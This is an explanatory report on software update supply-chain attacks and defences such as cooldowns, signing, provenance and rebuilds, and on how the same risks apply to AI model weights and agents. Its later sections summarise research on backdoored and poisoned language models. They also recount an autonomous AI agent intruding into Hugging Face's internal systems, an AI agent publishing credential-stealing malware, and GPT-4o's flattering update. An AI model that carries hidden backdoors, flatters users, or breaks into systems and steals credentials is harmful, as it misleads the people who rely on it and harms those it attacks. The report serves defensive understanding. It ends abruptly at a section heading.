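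Since 14 July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has by default waited until a release has been on its registry for three days before proposing it (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Security updates skip the wait, and projects can change the period or turn it off. This is close to the policy that the calculation supports, with a short wait for ordinary releases and none for urgent fixes. But the exemption applies only if someone has published a warning about the flaw, so an unannounced fix waits like any other release.

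Other tools have made different choices:

| Tool | What it delays | Length | On by default? | How to get a fix sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Proposed updates, in many languages | 3 days | Yes | Security updates skip the wait |
| pnpm 11 | JavaScript packages | 1 day | Yes | It takes a newer version if no older one fits |
| Bundler | Ruby packages | Chosen by the user | No | Set the wait to zero for one run |
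| Cargo | Rust packages | Chosen by the user | No | Ask for the exact version |
| VS Code | Automatic updates to the editor's add-ons | 2 hours | Yes | Update by hand |

Bundler, which installs packages from the RubyGems registry, gained its cooldown in June 2026. *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) suggests seven days. If every suitable version is too new, Bundler stops with a message instead of quietly installing one. Rust developers could first try Cargo's cooldown in test versions, and in October *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reported that the regular version would soon have it. VS Code's two-hour cooldown is very short, as the malicious axios releases stayed up for about three hours, and it doesn't apply to add-ons from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

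Some languages' package managers still lack a cooldown setting. *package managers need to cool down* found that the developers of the Go, PHP and Dart tools were still discussing one, but found no discussion of one for Java's Maven and Gradle or for Swift.

### Who uses them, and what they miss

Tanaka and colleagues found 1,462 active projects with a working Dependabot configuration among the 10,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. By the end of April 2026, ten months after the optional cooldown appeared, 135 of them, or 9%, had turned it on. No project gave it up entirely. Of the settings that specified a general delay, 64% used seven days. The few projects that later changed their general delay mostly moved from three or four days to seven.

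The researchers could identify the motive in 92 cases, and security was at least part of it in 83. In 43 of those, the developers were responding to a warning from a program that checks configurations for security problems. Adoption grew fastest in March and April, around the time of the axios attack, though the study can't show how much the attack contributed. The study ended before GitHub's default took effect, so it shows how few projects switched on a cooldown themselves but doesn't show how many have one now.

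Nobody has shown that waiting seven days is better than waiting three. Datadog Security Labs recommends waiting a week, or at least a day. The security company Snyk holds back its automatic upgrades for 21 days. In the larger of Santos-Grueiro's two sets, extending the wait from one day to seven would have avoided only another 7% of the malicious versions.

Dependabot's cooldown covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who installs a package by hand may still get a version that is ten minutes old. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes how his company closes this gap by routing its npm and PyPI downloads through one server, which hides any version less than seven days old. The server refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones he looked at were all normal releases. A cooldown like this delays normal releases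 every day but helps only when a package is hijacked.

*YUL* (2026), a paper about AI coding agents and the packages they install, notes that a project keeps running the old version until someone accepts the bot's proposed update, and a cooldown adds days to that delay.

Another way to avoid new releases is pinning, which means naming one exact version of a component and changing it only by hand. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of npm installations and found that pinning only the components a project names directly left more known flaws in place. In projects with about 500 or more components, it even increased exposure to malicious updates, because of how npm chooses versions for the other components. A quarter of the GitHub projects in the study were that large.

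A cooldown that covers indirect components avoids this problem, but tools differ in what their cooldowns cover. In pnpm and Bundler, cooldowns cover both the packages a developer explicitly installs and the packages that those packages need. In an article by ReversingLabs, a software-security company, the technology executive Vishal Agarwal objects that cooldowns apply only to explicitly installed packages, which is not true of these two tools.

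### Does someone else have to be hacked first?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to waiting on both moral and practical grounds. People who wait rely on others who install at once and become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for the release. If everyone waited a week, nobody would be left to notice an attack during that time, and the malicious version would reach everyone on the eighth day.

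This would be decisive if only victims discovered malicious releases, but security companies also scan new packages as they appear. In the TanStack attack, one such company alerted the project 26 minutes after the first malicious version was released, according to Jurković. The cooldown gives scanners a week to check a package, even if nobody has installed it. But users were the first to report the axios attack, so victims still make some of the discoveries.

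Many projects began to wait three days in July 2026 because of GitHub's default, which provides an early test. If detection depended heavily on these projects, malicious releases should now last longer. Jurković lists two hijacks since then, of the JavaScript package keyv in August and of LiteLLM, for the second time that year, in October. Both lasted less than two hours. There is no sign yet of slower detection, but two cases are weak evidence, and many installations don't go through Dependabot.

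The early testers can also be volunteers. A new package enters Debian's unstable edition first and normally moves to the testing edition after two to ten days, and people who use those editions know they are for testing. The xz backdoor was discovered at that stage. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that registries hold each upload in a queue before releasing it to anyone, which would give every user the same protection without any configuration. One community-run Ruby server, gem.coop, already offers a 48-hour delay to users who opt in.

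### Attackers who can afford to wait

A cooldown doesn't stop a malicious release that stays hidden longer than the wait. In the ReversingLabs article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security cites the xz attacker's patience and argues that people who delay updates are wrong to assume malicious code will quickly be obvious. A seven-day cooldown would not have blocked the altered versions of xz or event-stream.

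Woodruff's critics add that his ten attacks took place when hardly anyone used cooldowns. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) argues that his figures can't be used to predict how attackers would behave if everyone used them, and Agarwal expects patient attackers to delay the harmful part of an attack until the waiting period is over. This is a fair criticism of any estimate of u(d), including the one in the table, because attackers can change u(d).

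In the illustrative example, waiting seven days is safer than installing an ordinary release at once as long as fewer than 86% of malicious releases survive the week. About 17% do at present, so attackers would have to become far better at hiding before the wait did more harm than good. Hiding also carries risks for them, because a stolen password may stop working in the meantime and scanners can still read code that does nothing for a week. Groups as patient as the xz attacker can accept those risks, but most people who steal publishing credentials have so far preferred to act within hours.

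### Updaters without a setting

Most vendors' own updaters have no equivalent of a seven-day rule. Organisations with an IT department can often hold back updates centrally, but home users mostly take what the vendor sends. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that a participant at a meeting on government software supply chains described waiting from a day to several weeks as a recent refinement, though the example in the notes is a setting in the package manager pnpm.

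The missing setting matters less than it seems, because attackers in vendors' channels have usually stayed hidden for much longer than those on registries. Six of the eight takeovers compared earlier lasted weeks or months. A seven-day wait would have stopped the false cPGuard update, but probably not the attack on AOMEI, which changed a configuration file rather than a release.

If six in eight malicious vendor releases last at least a week, the illustrative risk of waiting seven days to install an ordinary release is 89 per million, compared with 100 for installing it at once. That small advantage would disappear for a browser, because attackers pursue browser flaws much more eagerly than those of an obscure component. However, the two most recent takeovers were also the shortest. If attackers on vendors' channels now prefer to strike quickly, as those on registries do, a short delay would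 become more valuable for vendor releases too, provided they contain no security fix.

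## Which defences protect the update channel, and where have they failed?

A cooldown helps only if somebody else finds the malicious release first. Other defences are meant to stop such a release from going out, make machines refuse it, or leave evidence that outsiders can check. Most cover one stage between the source code and the installer, and attackers have often got in at another.

### Several keys instead of one

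If an updater trusts a single signing key, a thief who copies that key can sign anything. The Update Framework, the design behind Pigweed's updater, assumes that somebody will eventually steal a key and limits what each one can do. It divides the signing among four roles:

- Root keys sign the list of keys that count for every role. Their holders keep them offline and seldom use them.
- Targets keys sign the fingerprint and size of each file on offer.
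- A snapshot key signs a list of the current versions of everything the targets keys have signed, so an attacker can't combine old and new parts.
- A timestamp key confirms which snapshot is the latest. The confirmation expires quickly, and a server renews it automatically.

Everything signed under these roles has a version number and an expiry date. A machine rejects anything that has expired or is older than what it has already seen. Without these rules, an attacker who controlled a server could keep offering an old release with a known flaw. An ordinary signature doesn't prevent this, because the old release was genuine when its maker signed it. An attacker who can keep machines on an old version can go on using old exploits, however quickly the maker writes fixes.

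A role can also require several keys, which is called threshold signing. Suppose three people hold one key each and any two must sign. If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The maker can also keep releasing updates after losing one key. But if all the keys are on one company network, stealing one makes it easier to steal the others. Extra signers also don't help if they all approve whatever the same build system gives them, so SolarWinds could have required ten signatures and still released the altered program.

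Nobody publishes a count of the updaters that use the framework. It has a variant for cars, called Uptane. Python's developers accepted a plan in 2020 to add the framework to PyPI, but the changes PyPI made in 2026 did not include it.

### A public record of every signature

A transparency log is a public list. Anyone can add entries, but nobody can remove them undetected. The log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint stands for the whole list. Changing any entry changes that final fingerprint. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 fingerprints, so an updater can check the proof almost instantly.

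Sigstore is a free signing service that uses such a log. A developer or an automated build logs in to prove its identity, receives a certificate that lasts ten minutes, signs the release and publicly records the signature. The signer then has no long-lived key to steal. npm uses Sigstore for its provenance records. The Go programming language has its own log, and since 2019 its tools have checked each component's fingerprint against it by default.

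Go's check would have prevented something like the Trivy attack, in which attackers made old, trusted version labels point to new code. A log would also have made the Notepad++ attack harder to hide. The attackers sent a false update to a few selected victims, and if the updater had accepted only logged files, they would have had to publish evidence of that update.

But a log records malicious signatures as well as good ones, so somebody has to notice the bad entry. A software maker can easily spot a signature it never made, though a malicious signature is much harder to spot when the attacker signs through the maker's usual process.

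### Records of how a release was built

Provenance can cover the whole path from source code to release. One framework for this is in-toto, whose record format SLSA uses. A project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Each step produces a signed record of its input and output files, and the receiver checks these records against the plan.

SLSA grades build systems by how hard their build records are to fake. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing credentials. npm's automatic provenance reaches Level 2.

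SLSA (2026) explains why this difference mattered in the TanStack attack of May 2026. The attackers got their code to run in one of the project's automated checks, where it left altered files in a store that the release process also used. When the release process ran, their code took its identity token and published the 84 malicious versions. The provenance was valid and named the right repository and process. Several reports credited the packages with Level 3, but the build service did not meet that standard. SLSA's maintainers think a build service that met it would have blocked the attack.

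Both release runs that published malicious versions failed because a test found a problem, but the packages were already out. SLSA's maintainers recommend an alert whenever a failed run publishes anything. Such an alert would have taken little effort to set up, though an outside company warned TanStack within 26 minutes anyway.

Attackers have repeated the trick of publishing with valid provenance:

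- On 1 June, they published more than 30 Red Hat packages containing the Miasma worm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how they used a maintainer's account to add a false release process to temporary branches, which are side copies of the code. The protections on the main branch never came into play.
- In August, they published ten malicious versions of a tool for generating website code, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).
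- In September, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another such package, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

In all these cases provenance gave users no warning. It is more useful against attackers who publish from outside a project's own build process. The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, so a user who required a record from LiteLLM's build process would have rejected them. Package managers mostly don't require one, and many projects couldn't supply it. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* found that about half of 27 of npm's most-downloaded packages did not use the publishing method that creates provenance automatically. Commit sells package scores and the sample is tiny, but no better figure exists.

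### Building it twice

A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Outsiders can then rebuild a release and compare their copy with the published one. Making a build reproducible takes some work, because build tools often insert the time, the folder name or other details that differ between machines.

Rebuilding software and comparing the results can expose tampering during the build, as happened at SolarWinds and CCleaner. Signatures and provenance don't reveal it, because they authenticate whatever the build system produced. SLSA's maintainers point out that independent rebuilders would also have escaped the TanStack attack, since they don't share the project's store of build files. A company that keeps its source code secret can rebuild its releases internally. SolarWinds began doing this after its attack, by building each release on separate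 systems and comparing them.

The xz backdoor would have been harder to catch by comparing independent builds. One part of it was in the maintainer's release archive but not in the public repository. Linux distributions built their packages from the archive, so a second build from the same archive would have contained the backdoor too. A build from the repository would have differed, but release archives often differ from repositories for innocent reasons, so somebody would still have had to investigate the difference.

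Debian's volunteers can reproduce most of its packages exactly, and the Tor Browser and Bitcoin Core projects release reproducible builds. Ordinary updaters rarely check these results before installing an update, so users would at best get a warning about a mismatch.

### A few machines first

In a staged rollout, a maker offers a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and then widens the release. In the earlier example, a malicious release withdrawn after three hours reached about 8,300 of 100,000 fast-updating machines. If the maker had offered it to only 1% of machines on the first day, it would have reached about 83.

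Staged rollout works best against obvious failures. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company has since introduced staged rollout. Malware that stays hidden for months, like the altered Orion software, would pass through every stage. The method also fails if the attacker controls the server that decides who gets the update.

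Google and many other large vendors release updates in stages. When a security fix is urgent, however, a slow rollout leaves some users unpatched for longer, as a cooldown does.

### What the registries changed in 2026

npm and PyPI changed several of their rules after the attacks of March and May 2026. GitHub, which owns npm, also changed the system on which many projects build their releases.

| Month | Change | Who gets it |
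|---|---|---|
| May | npm lets a maintainer approve each release with a second proof of identity | Projects that opt in |
| June | npm makes important accounts read-only for 72 hours after an email change or the use of a recovery code | High-impact accounts, automatically |
| June | GitHub stops builds triggered by untrusted changes from altering stored files that release builds use | Everyone |
| July | npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' installation scripts by default | Everyone who upgrades |
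| July | PyPI refuses new files for releases older than 14 days | Everyone |
| July | npm announces malware scans before a release becomes available | Everyone, from an unstated date |
| October | GitHub offers a package firewall | Large customers, as a preview |

The June change to stored files addressed one of the weaknesses behind the TanStack attack. GitHub says no single measure can stop these attacks, so it aims to block as many of their steps as it can.

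npm 12 runs an installation script only if the project has approved it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Trent (2026) explains in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that npm normally skips an unapproved script with a warning and still installs the package. Malicious code in the package itself can then run when somebody uses it. The Miasma worm had already bypassed installation scripts in June, a month before npm 12 came out.

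Since July, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, which protects old releases that people already trust. Before that, anyone with a stolen publishing token could add an infected file to a version that was years old, and a cooldown based on the version's age would not have protected users. As far as PyPI knows, nobody had done so. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that the idea dated from January 2024 but stalled because some projects add files to old releases to support new versions of Python. The LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks in March 2026 revived it. PyPI then checked its 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old.

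npm's scanning is harder to judge because npm has published no detection rate. Checks normally delay a release by about five minutes, after which npm publishes it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but notes that npm was already scanning every version after publication when the big attacks happened. In April GitHub had said that a person confirmed each detection, because even a 1% rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware finds this hard to reconcile with a five-minute check. The option to hold a doubtful release for review partly answers that objection, but only if npm has enough reviewers. A quick scan would probably catch copies of known malware and miss code that stays harmless for weeks.

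Human approval is a stronger barrier against stolen credentials. With npm's staged publishing, a build system can submit a release, but a maintainer has to approve it before anyone can install it. Since September, developers have also been able to create tokens that can submit releases but not publish them. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens still allow other changes to a package and need the same care as any other. npm plans to stop tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing directly around January 2027. Until then, an attacker who steals one can still use it to publish a malicious update.

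The package firewall protects companies that install packages. It sits between their machines and npm, and blocks versions that are too new, have a malware warning or lack the provenance that earlier versions had. According to GitHub (2026), it covers only npm packages, and each machine has to be set up to use it.

Jurković lists two hijacks after July, one of keyv in August and one of LiteLLM in October. LiteLLM had already been hijacked in March. This doesn't show that the new rules failed, since many are optional and two hijacks are too few to reveal a trend. If the rules do make hijacking harder, some attackers may go back to exploiting known flaws, just as faster patching may push them towards update channels.

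### The flaw in trusted publishing

Registries want developers to replace long-lived tokens with trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and release process may publish a package. When the process runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes. As a result, fewer infected machines hold a credential that a thief can use later.

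In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in this system that it called SlugFest. npm had identified a repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives it. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, somebody else could register the old name and publish the package without stealing anything, and the false release would have had valid provenance.

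Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That is less than 1% of axios's downloads, so most of the packages were obscure. A package was exposed only if someone could claim the old name, which GitHub prevents for some popular repositories, and the linked repository had never published a version of the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

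Myers told Zorz that it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw, and Bloom demonstrated it only on its own package. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that people were still using such packages, but not that anyone had hijacked one.

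Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later, but the fix came only on 2 October, 118 days after the report. Bloom says six of its messages went unanswered after 8 July. GitHub knew of the general danger, because it was already adding permanent numbers to the standard identity field in its tokens. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* gives 18 June as the date GitHub would start enforcing that change.

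npm now cancels a new link between a package and a repository unless the repository publishes the package within 48 hours. The first successful release ties the link to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub's statement leaves open whether this also happened for links that had published before the change.

Trusted publishing is still probably safer than long-lived tokens. The known attackers who abused it had to get into a project's account or release process, while anyone who steals a long-lived token can publish from anywhere until the owner cancels it.

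### The defences against the known attacks

The table shows what each defence would probably have done, but no one has tested this. It assumes that the maker had set up the defence properly, users' machines enforced it, and the holders of the extra keys rejected releases they did not expect. "Limited" means fewer victims or earlier discovery. For rollout, the table also assumes that package registries could release in stages, which they generally don't.

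| Attack and way in | Several keys, held apart | Public log | Provenance | Independent rebuild | Staged rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, SolarWinds, 3CX, DAEMON Tools: build system | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Missed |
| ASUS: signing server | Stopped | Limited | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| Notepad++: hosting server | Stopped | Limited | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| cPGuard: update storage | Stopped | Limited | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
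| AOMEI: configuration files | Stopped | Limited | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| xz: trusted contributor | Missed | Missed | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| LiteLLM, Telnyx: stolen credentials | Stopped | Limited | Stopped | Stopped | Limited |
| axios: maintainer's computer | Stopped | Limited | Stopped | Stopped | Limited |
| TanStack: release process | Stopped | Missed | Missed at Level 2 | Stopped | Limited |
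| Red Hat: maintainer's account | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Limited | Limited |

M.E.Doc is missing because the public record doesn't show how the backdoor got into its official updates. AOMEI belongs under several keys only if the maker signs its configuration files as well as its programs. For axios, the second key would have had to belong to another person, because the attackers controlled the maintainer's computer. Many packages have only one maintainer, so they can't use this defence.

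The xz entry under staged rollout describes what actually happened, since Freund found the backdoor while it was still in test editions of Linux. Independent rebuilding is the only defence in the table that stops attacks on build systems, which include some of the most damaging cases, but ordinary updaters hardly ever enforce it.

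## Do updates to AI model weights carry the same risks?

The weights of a large AI model are the many billions of numbers it learned in training, and they determine what it does. Makers improve a model by releasing new weights, so anyone who can alter the weights on their way to users can change the model's behaviour. Independent rebuilding, which stops attacks on build systems, is of little use here because training a large model again costs far too much, and a second run normally produces different numbers.

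### How weights reach users

Some makers publish their weights on public hubs. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosts more than three million models for over 18 million people, according to the business news site Verdict, and NVIDIA has agreed to buy it. JFrog, which sells tools for managing software components, reports in its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) that the hub gained 1.4 million new models in 2025, 41% more than the year before.

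A developer's program requests a model from the hub by the publisher's account name and the model's name. Unless the developer specifies a version, the program gets the latest one, so if the publisher replaces the files, the program will fetch the new ones the next time it loads the model from the hub.

Developers can prevent this by pinning the model to a commit, which is one recorded state of its files. A version label such as "v1.0" is not enough, because the publisher, or anyone who steals the publisher's password, can move the label to different files. The Trivy attackers moved labels this way on GitHub. Bandit's *B615*, a rule in a tool that checks Python code for security problems, flags downloads that rely on such labels. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* is stricter and by default stops with an error if it has no pinned commit for a model.

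Many developers also use adapters, which are files of adjustments that a developer adds to somebody else's base model, for instance to make it better at legal questions. An adapter is often less than a hundredth of the base model's size. Anyone who uses one depends on two publishers, and a change by either changes the result. An adapter normally includes the name of its base model, and the loading software can fetch that model automatically, much as a package manager fetches dependencies.

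Most people never download any weights. ChatGPT, for example, runs on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can replace the model there at any time. Users can't delay or inspect the change. Some providers let developers choose a fixed, dated version, but developers have to trust the provider not to change it.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. OpenAI's tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The change was accidental, but it shows that a developer with full access to a model can miss a change that users soon notice.

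### Model files that run code

Model files can be dangerous even if the weights are sound. Developers traditionally saved models with pickle, a Python storage method whose files can run commands when opened. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes such files on Hugging Face that contained backdoors. JFrog identified 495 malicious models on the hub that could steal credentials, run system commands or give an outsider control of the machine. If all of them arrived in 2025, they were about one in 2,800 of that year's new models. But many companies use such hubs. In JFrog's (2026) survey of 1,508 IT professionals, 53% of organisations ran at least some models themselves.

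A newer format called safetensors fixes this problem. A safetensors file contains only the numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, so opening it doesn't run any code. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models* (2025), the company's main library loads the safetensors copy of a model if there is one.

Hugging Face checks the older files with a scanner called Picklescan, which looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. A researcher at ReversingLabs told CyberScoop, a security news site, that such a list can't keep up with new threats. ReversingLabs had found two malicious models that got past the scanner.

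Even with safetensors, a download may be unsafe because a model's repository can also contain programs. Hugging Face's software is supposed to run these only with the user's permission. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generation models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Users can fix such flaws only by updating the library, so loading a model safely also depends on ordinary software patches.

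In the best-documented cases, the victims picked the wrong model, as with lookalike packages on npm. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* reports that one fake, in May 2026, copied OpenAI's description of its Privacy Filter almost word for word. In November an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the malware first ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no other victim.

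### Changed weights without any code

An attacker can also change what a model does without adding any code. When a company patches a program, a reviewer can read the changed lines. But new weights may differ from the old ones in every number, and a reviewer can't interpret any single number. A malware scanner finds nothing because the weights contain no program.

The attacker may not need access to the publisher's account. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from public websites. Someone who plants the right text there may be able to give a model a backdoor, here meaning a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular phrase.

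In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text, or fewer than two words in a million. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models much harder to attack. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and it is unclear whether so few documents would be enough to cause more harmful behaviour or to poison the largest models now in use.

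Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers planted backdoors in their own models and found that ordinary safety training left them in place, particularly in the largest models. A developer who adapts a poisoned model may therefore pass the backdoor on.

Backdoor detection has improved a little. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open models that works partly by getting a model to repeat the poisoned examples it has memorised. It needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a hosted model. It also works best on backdoors that always produce the same response, so one that subtly changed a model's advice would be harder to find.

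### Account names that anyone can take over

Attackers can sometimes take over a model's name without breaking into anything. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account's name and publish a model under the old model's name. Programs that requested the model by name would then receive the new account owner's files.

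If the organisation had deleted its models, users' programs would have stopped working in the meantime, which might have alerted them. But if a company moves its models to a new account after a merger and then deletes the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new account and users' programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirection ends, but users see no interruption.

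Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which offer catalogues of models that customers can run in the cloud. Both still listed models whose accounts no longer existed. The researchers took over the names of such accounts, published test models under them and got into the cloud environments that ran them, then removed the harmful part of the models. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. They told Google in February 2025, and it now checks its catalogue every day for models whose accounts have disappeared. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano still considered the wider problem unsolved.

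npm's trusted publishing had much the same weakness, as did the abandoned web addresses of Time4Popcorn. Pinning protects against it, because the stranger's repository would not contain the pinned commit and the download would fail.

### What a signature on a model proves

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing models that the Open Source Security Foundation published in June 2025. The publisher lists every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces the model can process), and records a fingerprint of each. One signature covers the whole list. Publishers can use a company certificate, a plain key or Sigstore.

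NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing standard, says Google's Kaggle hub is also adopting it. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has published a guide to the stages of adoption, with NVIDIA as its example. Figures are lacking for how many models are signed or how many users check the signatures.

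Checking a model's signature usually takes extra effort. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step that requires installing other tools.

As with programs, a valid signature doesn't show how the model behaves. A maker who unknowingly trains a model on poisoned text will sign the poisoned weights. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as the sources of the training data, which users could investigate, but these details wouldn't prove that the data were clean.

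The table shows what each precaution would probably do if the user applied it properly.

| How the harm gets in | Safetensors | Pinned commit | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands hidden in the weights file | Stopped | Missed if the pinned files already had them | Missed if the publisher put them there |
| Reused account name | Altered weights get through | Stopped | Stopped |
| Stolen publishing token | Altered weights get through | Stopped if the user pinned before the theft | Stopped unless the thief can also sign |
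| Poisoned training text | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Has anyone hijacked an update to a popular model?

There is no publicly known case of attackers taking over a widely used model and sending its users altered weights as an update.

Attackers have had opportunities to tamper with models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent entered part of Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset and spent a weekend moving between groups of internal servers. The Record, a security news site, links the intrusion to OpenAI, which did not say how long the agent had access before anyone detected it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face was more definite about its own published software, which it had checked and found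 clean, but checking the millions of models that other people publish is a much larger job.

Attackers could also use leaked credentials. JFrog searched public software files and found 524 Hugging Face tokens, of which 454 (87%) still worked, compared with 18.5% of credentials across all services. Some of the Hugging Face tokens probably permit only downloads, but others might let an attacker replace a company's model.

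The nearest thing to a malicious model update came in November 2026, when an account published two models containing a hidden Windows program that gave an outsider control of the computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program was inactive until an update on 26 November added the trigger, so earlier downloads contained the malware without the trigger. The models were hardly popular, with 1,946 downloads by the next day, and the uploader had controlled them from the start. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that a researcher found them and three other malicious models by scanning all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face.

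The closest case among hosted models is Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025 somebody changed Grok's standing instructions on the social network X, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. The weights stayed the same, but the change affected users as a bad update would, and they could not refuse it.

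Altered weights are hard to notice, so a successful attack could have stayed hidden. Criminals also have easier ways to reach the same people. Whoever hijacks a package like LiteLLM can immediately steal passwords from AI developers' machines, which altered weights can't do by themselves. That alone probably explains why criminals haven't turned to altering weights. A government that wanted to influence a model's answers would have more use for altered weights, and more reason to keep them secret.

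### Where the comparison with software patches breaks down

New weights rarely fix anything as urgent as a flaw that attackers are already using. For downloaded weights, the unfixed-flaw term in the earlier formula for the risk of waiting is therefore close to zero, and a user can pin a model for months with little downside. Faster software patching gives these users no reason to accept new weights sooner, so amplification hardly applies to them.

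Waiting briefly before installing an update also helps less with models than with packages, because it relies on somebody finding the malicious release in the meantime. Scanners could find malicious code in model files, but nobody can yet scan reliably for altered weights.

Bad weights are also harder to recall. Google can send a corrected version of Chrome to every machine that runs it, but downloaded weights have no updater of their own. Other developers turn popular models into adapted or compressed versions and publish them under their own names, and these stay available when a hub removes the original. Faisal reports that after Hugging Face disabled the five malicious models, a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models.

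The provider of a hosted model can undo a bad change for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a malicious change could also reach everyone at once, and users couldn't protect themselves with a cooldown or a pinned commit. They also don't have a copy of the old weights to compare with the new ones.

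## Do AI agents and their add-ons carry the same risks?

No publicly known attack has hijacked the weights of a popular model, but attackers have repeatedly hijacked software that uses such models. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending email, until it finishes a task. Most of the known victims used coding agents, presumably because these run on developers' computers, which hold credentials worth stealing.

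### The parts of an agent that change

The agent's own program updates like any other application. Many coding agents also come as extensions, which are add-ons that a code editor downloads from a marketplace and often updates automatically.

Agents reach outside services through tool servers, which are small programs that offer actions such as "send this email". Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024 that lets the same server work with many AI programs. A tool server may run on the user's machine with the user's access rights, and people usually install it straight from its author's code repository.

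A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that gives an agent a new ability. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products now use it. Marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major ones require no security review. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes these marketplaces as "ship-first, secure-later".

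Finally, a coding agent installs packages from npm or PyPI whenever its task seems to need them. The user may never learn which ones.

### Hijacked programs and extensions

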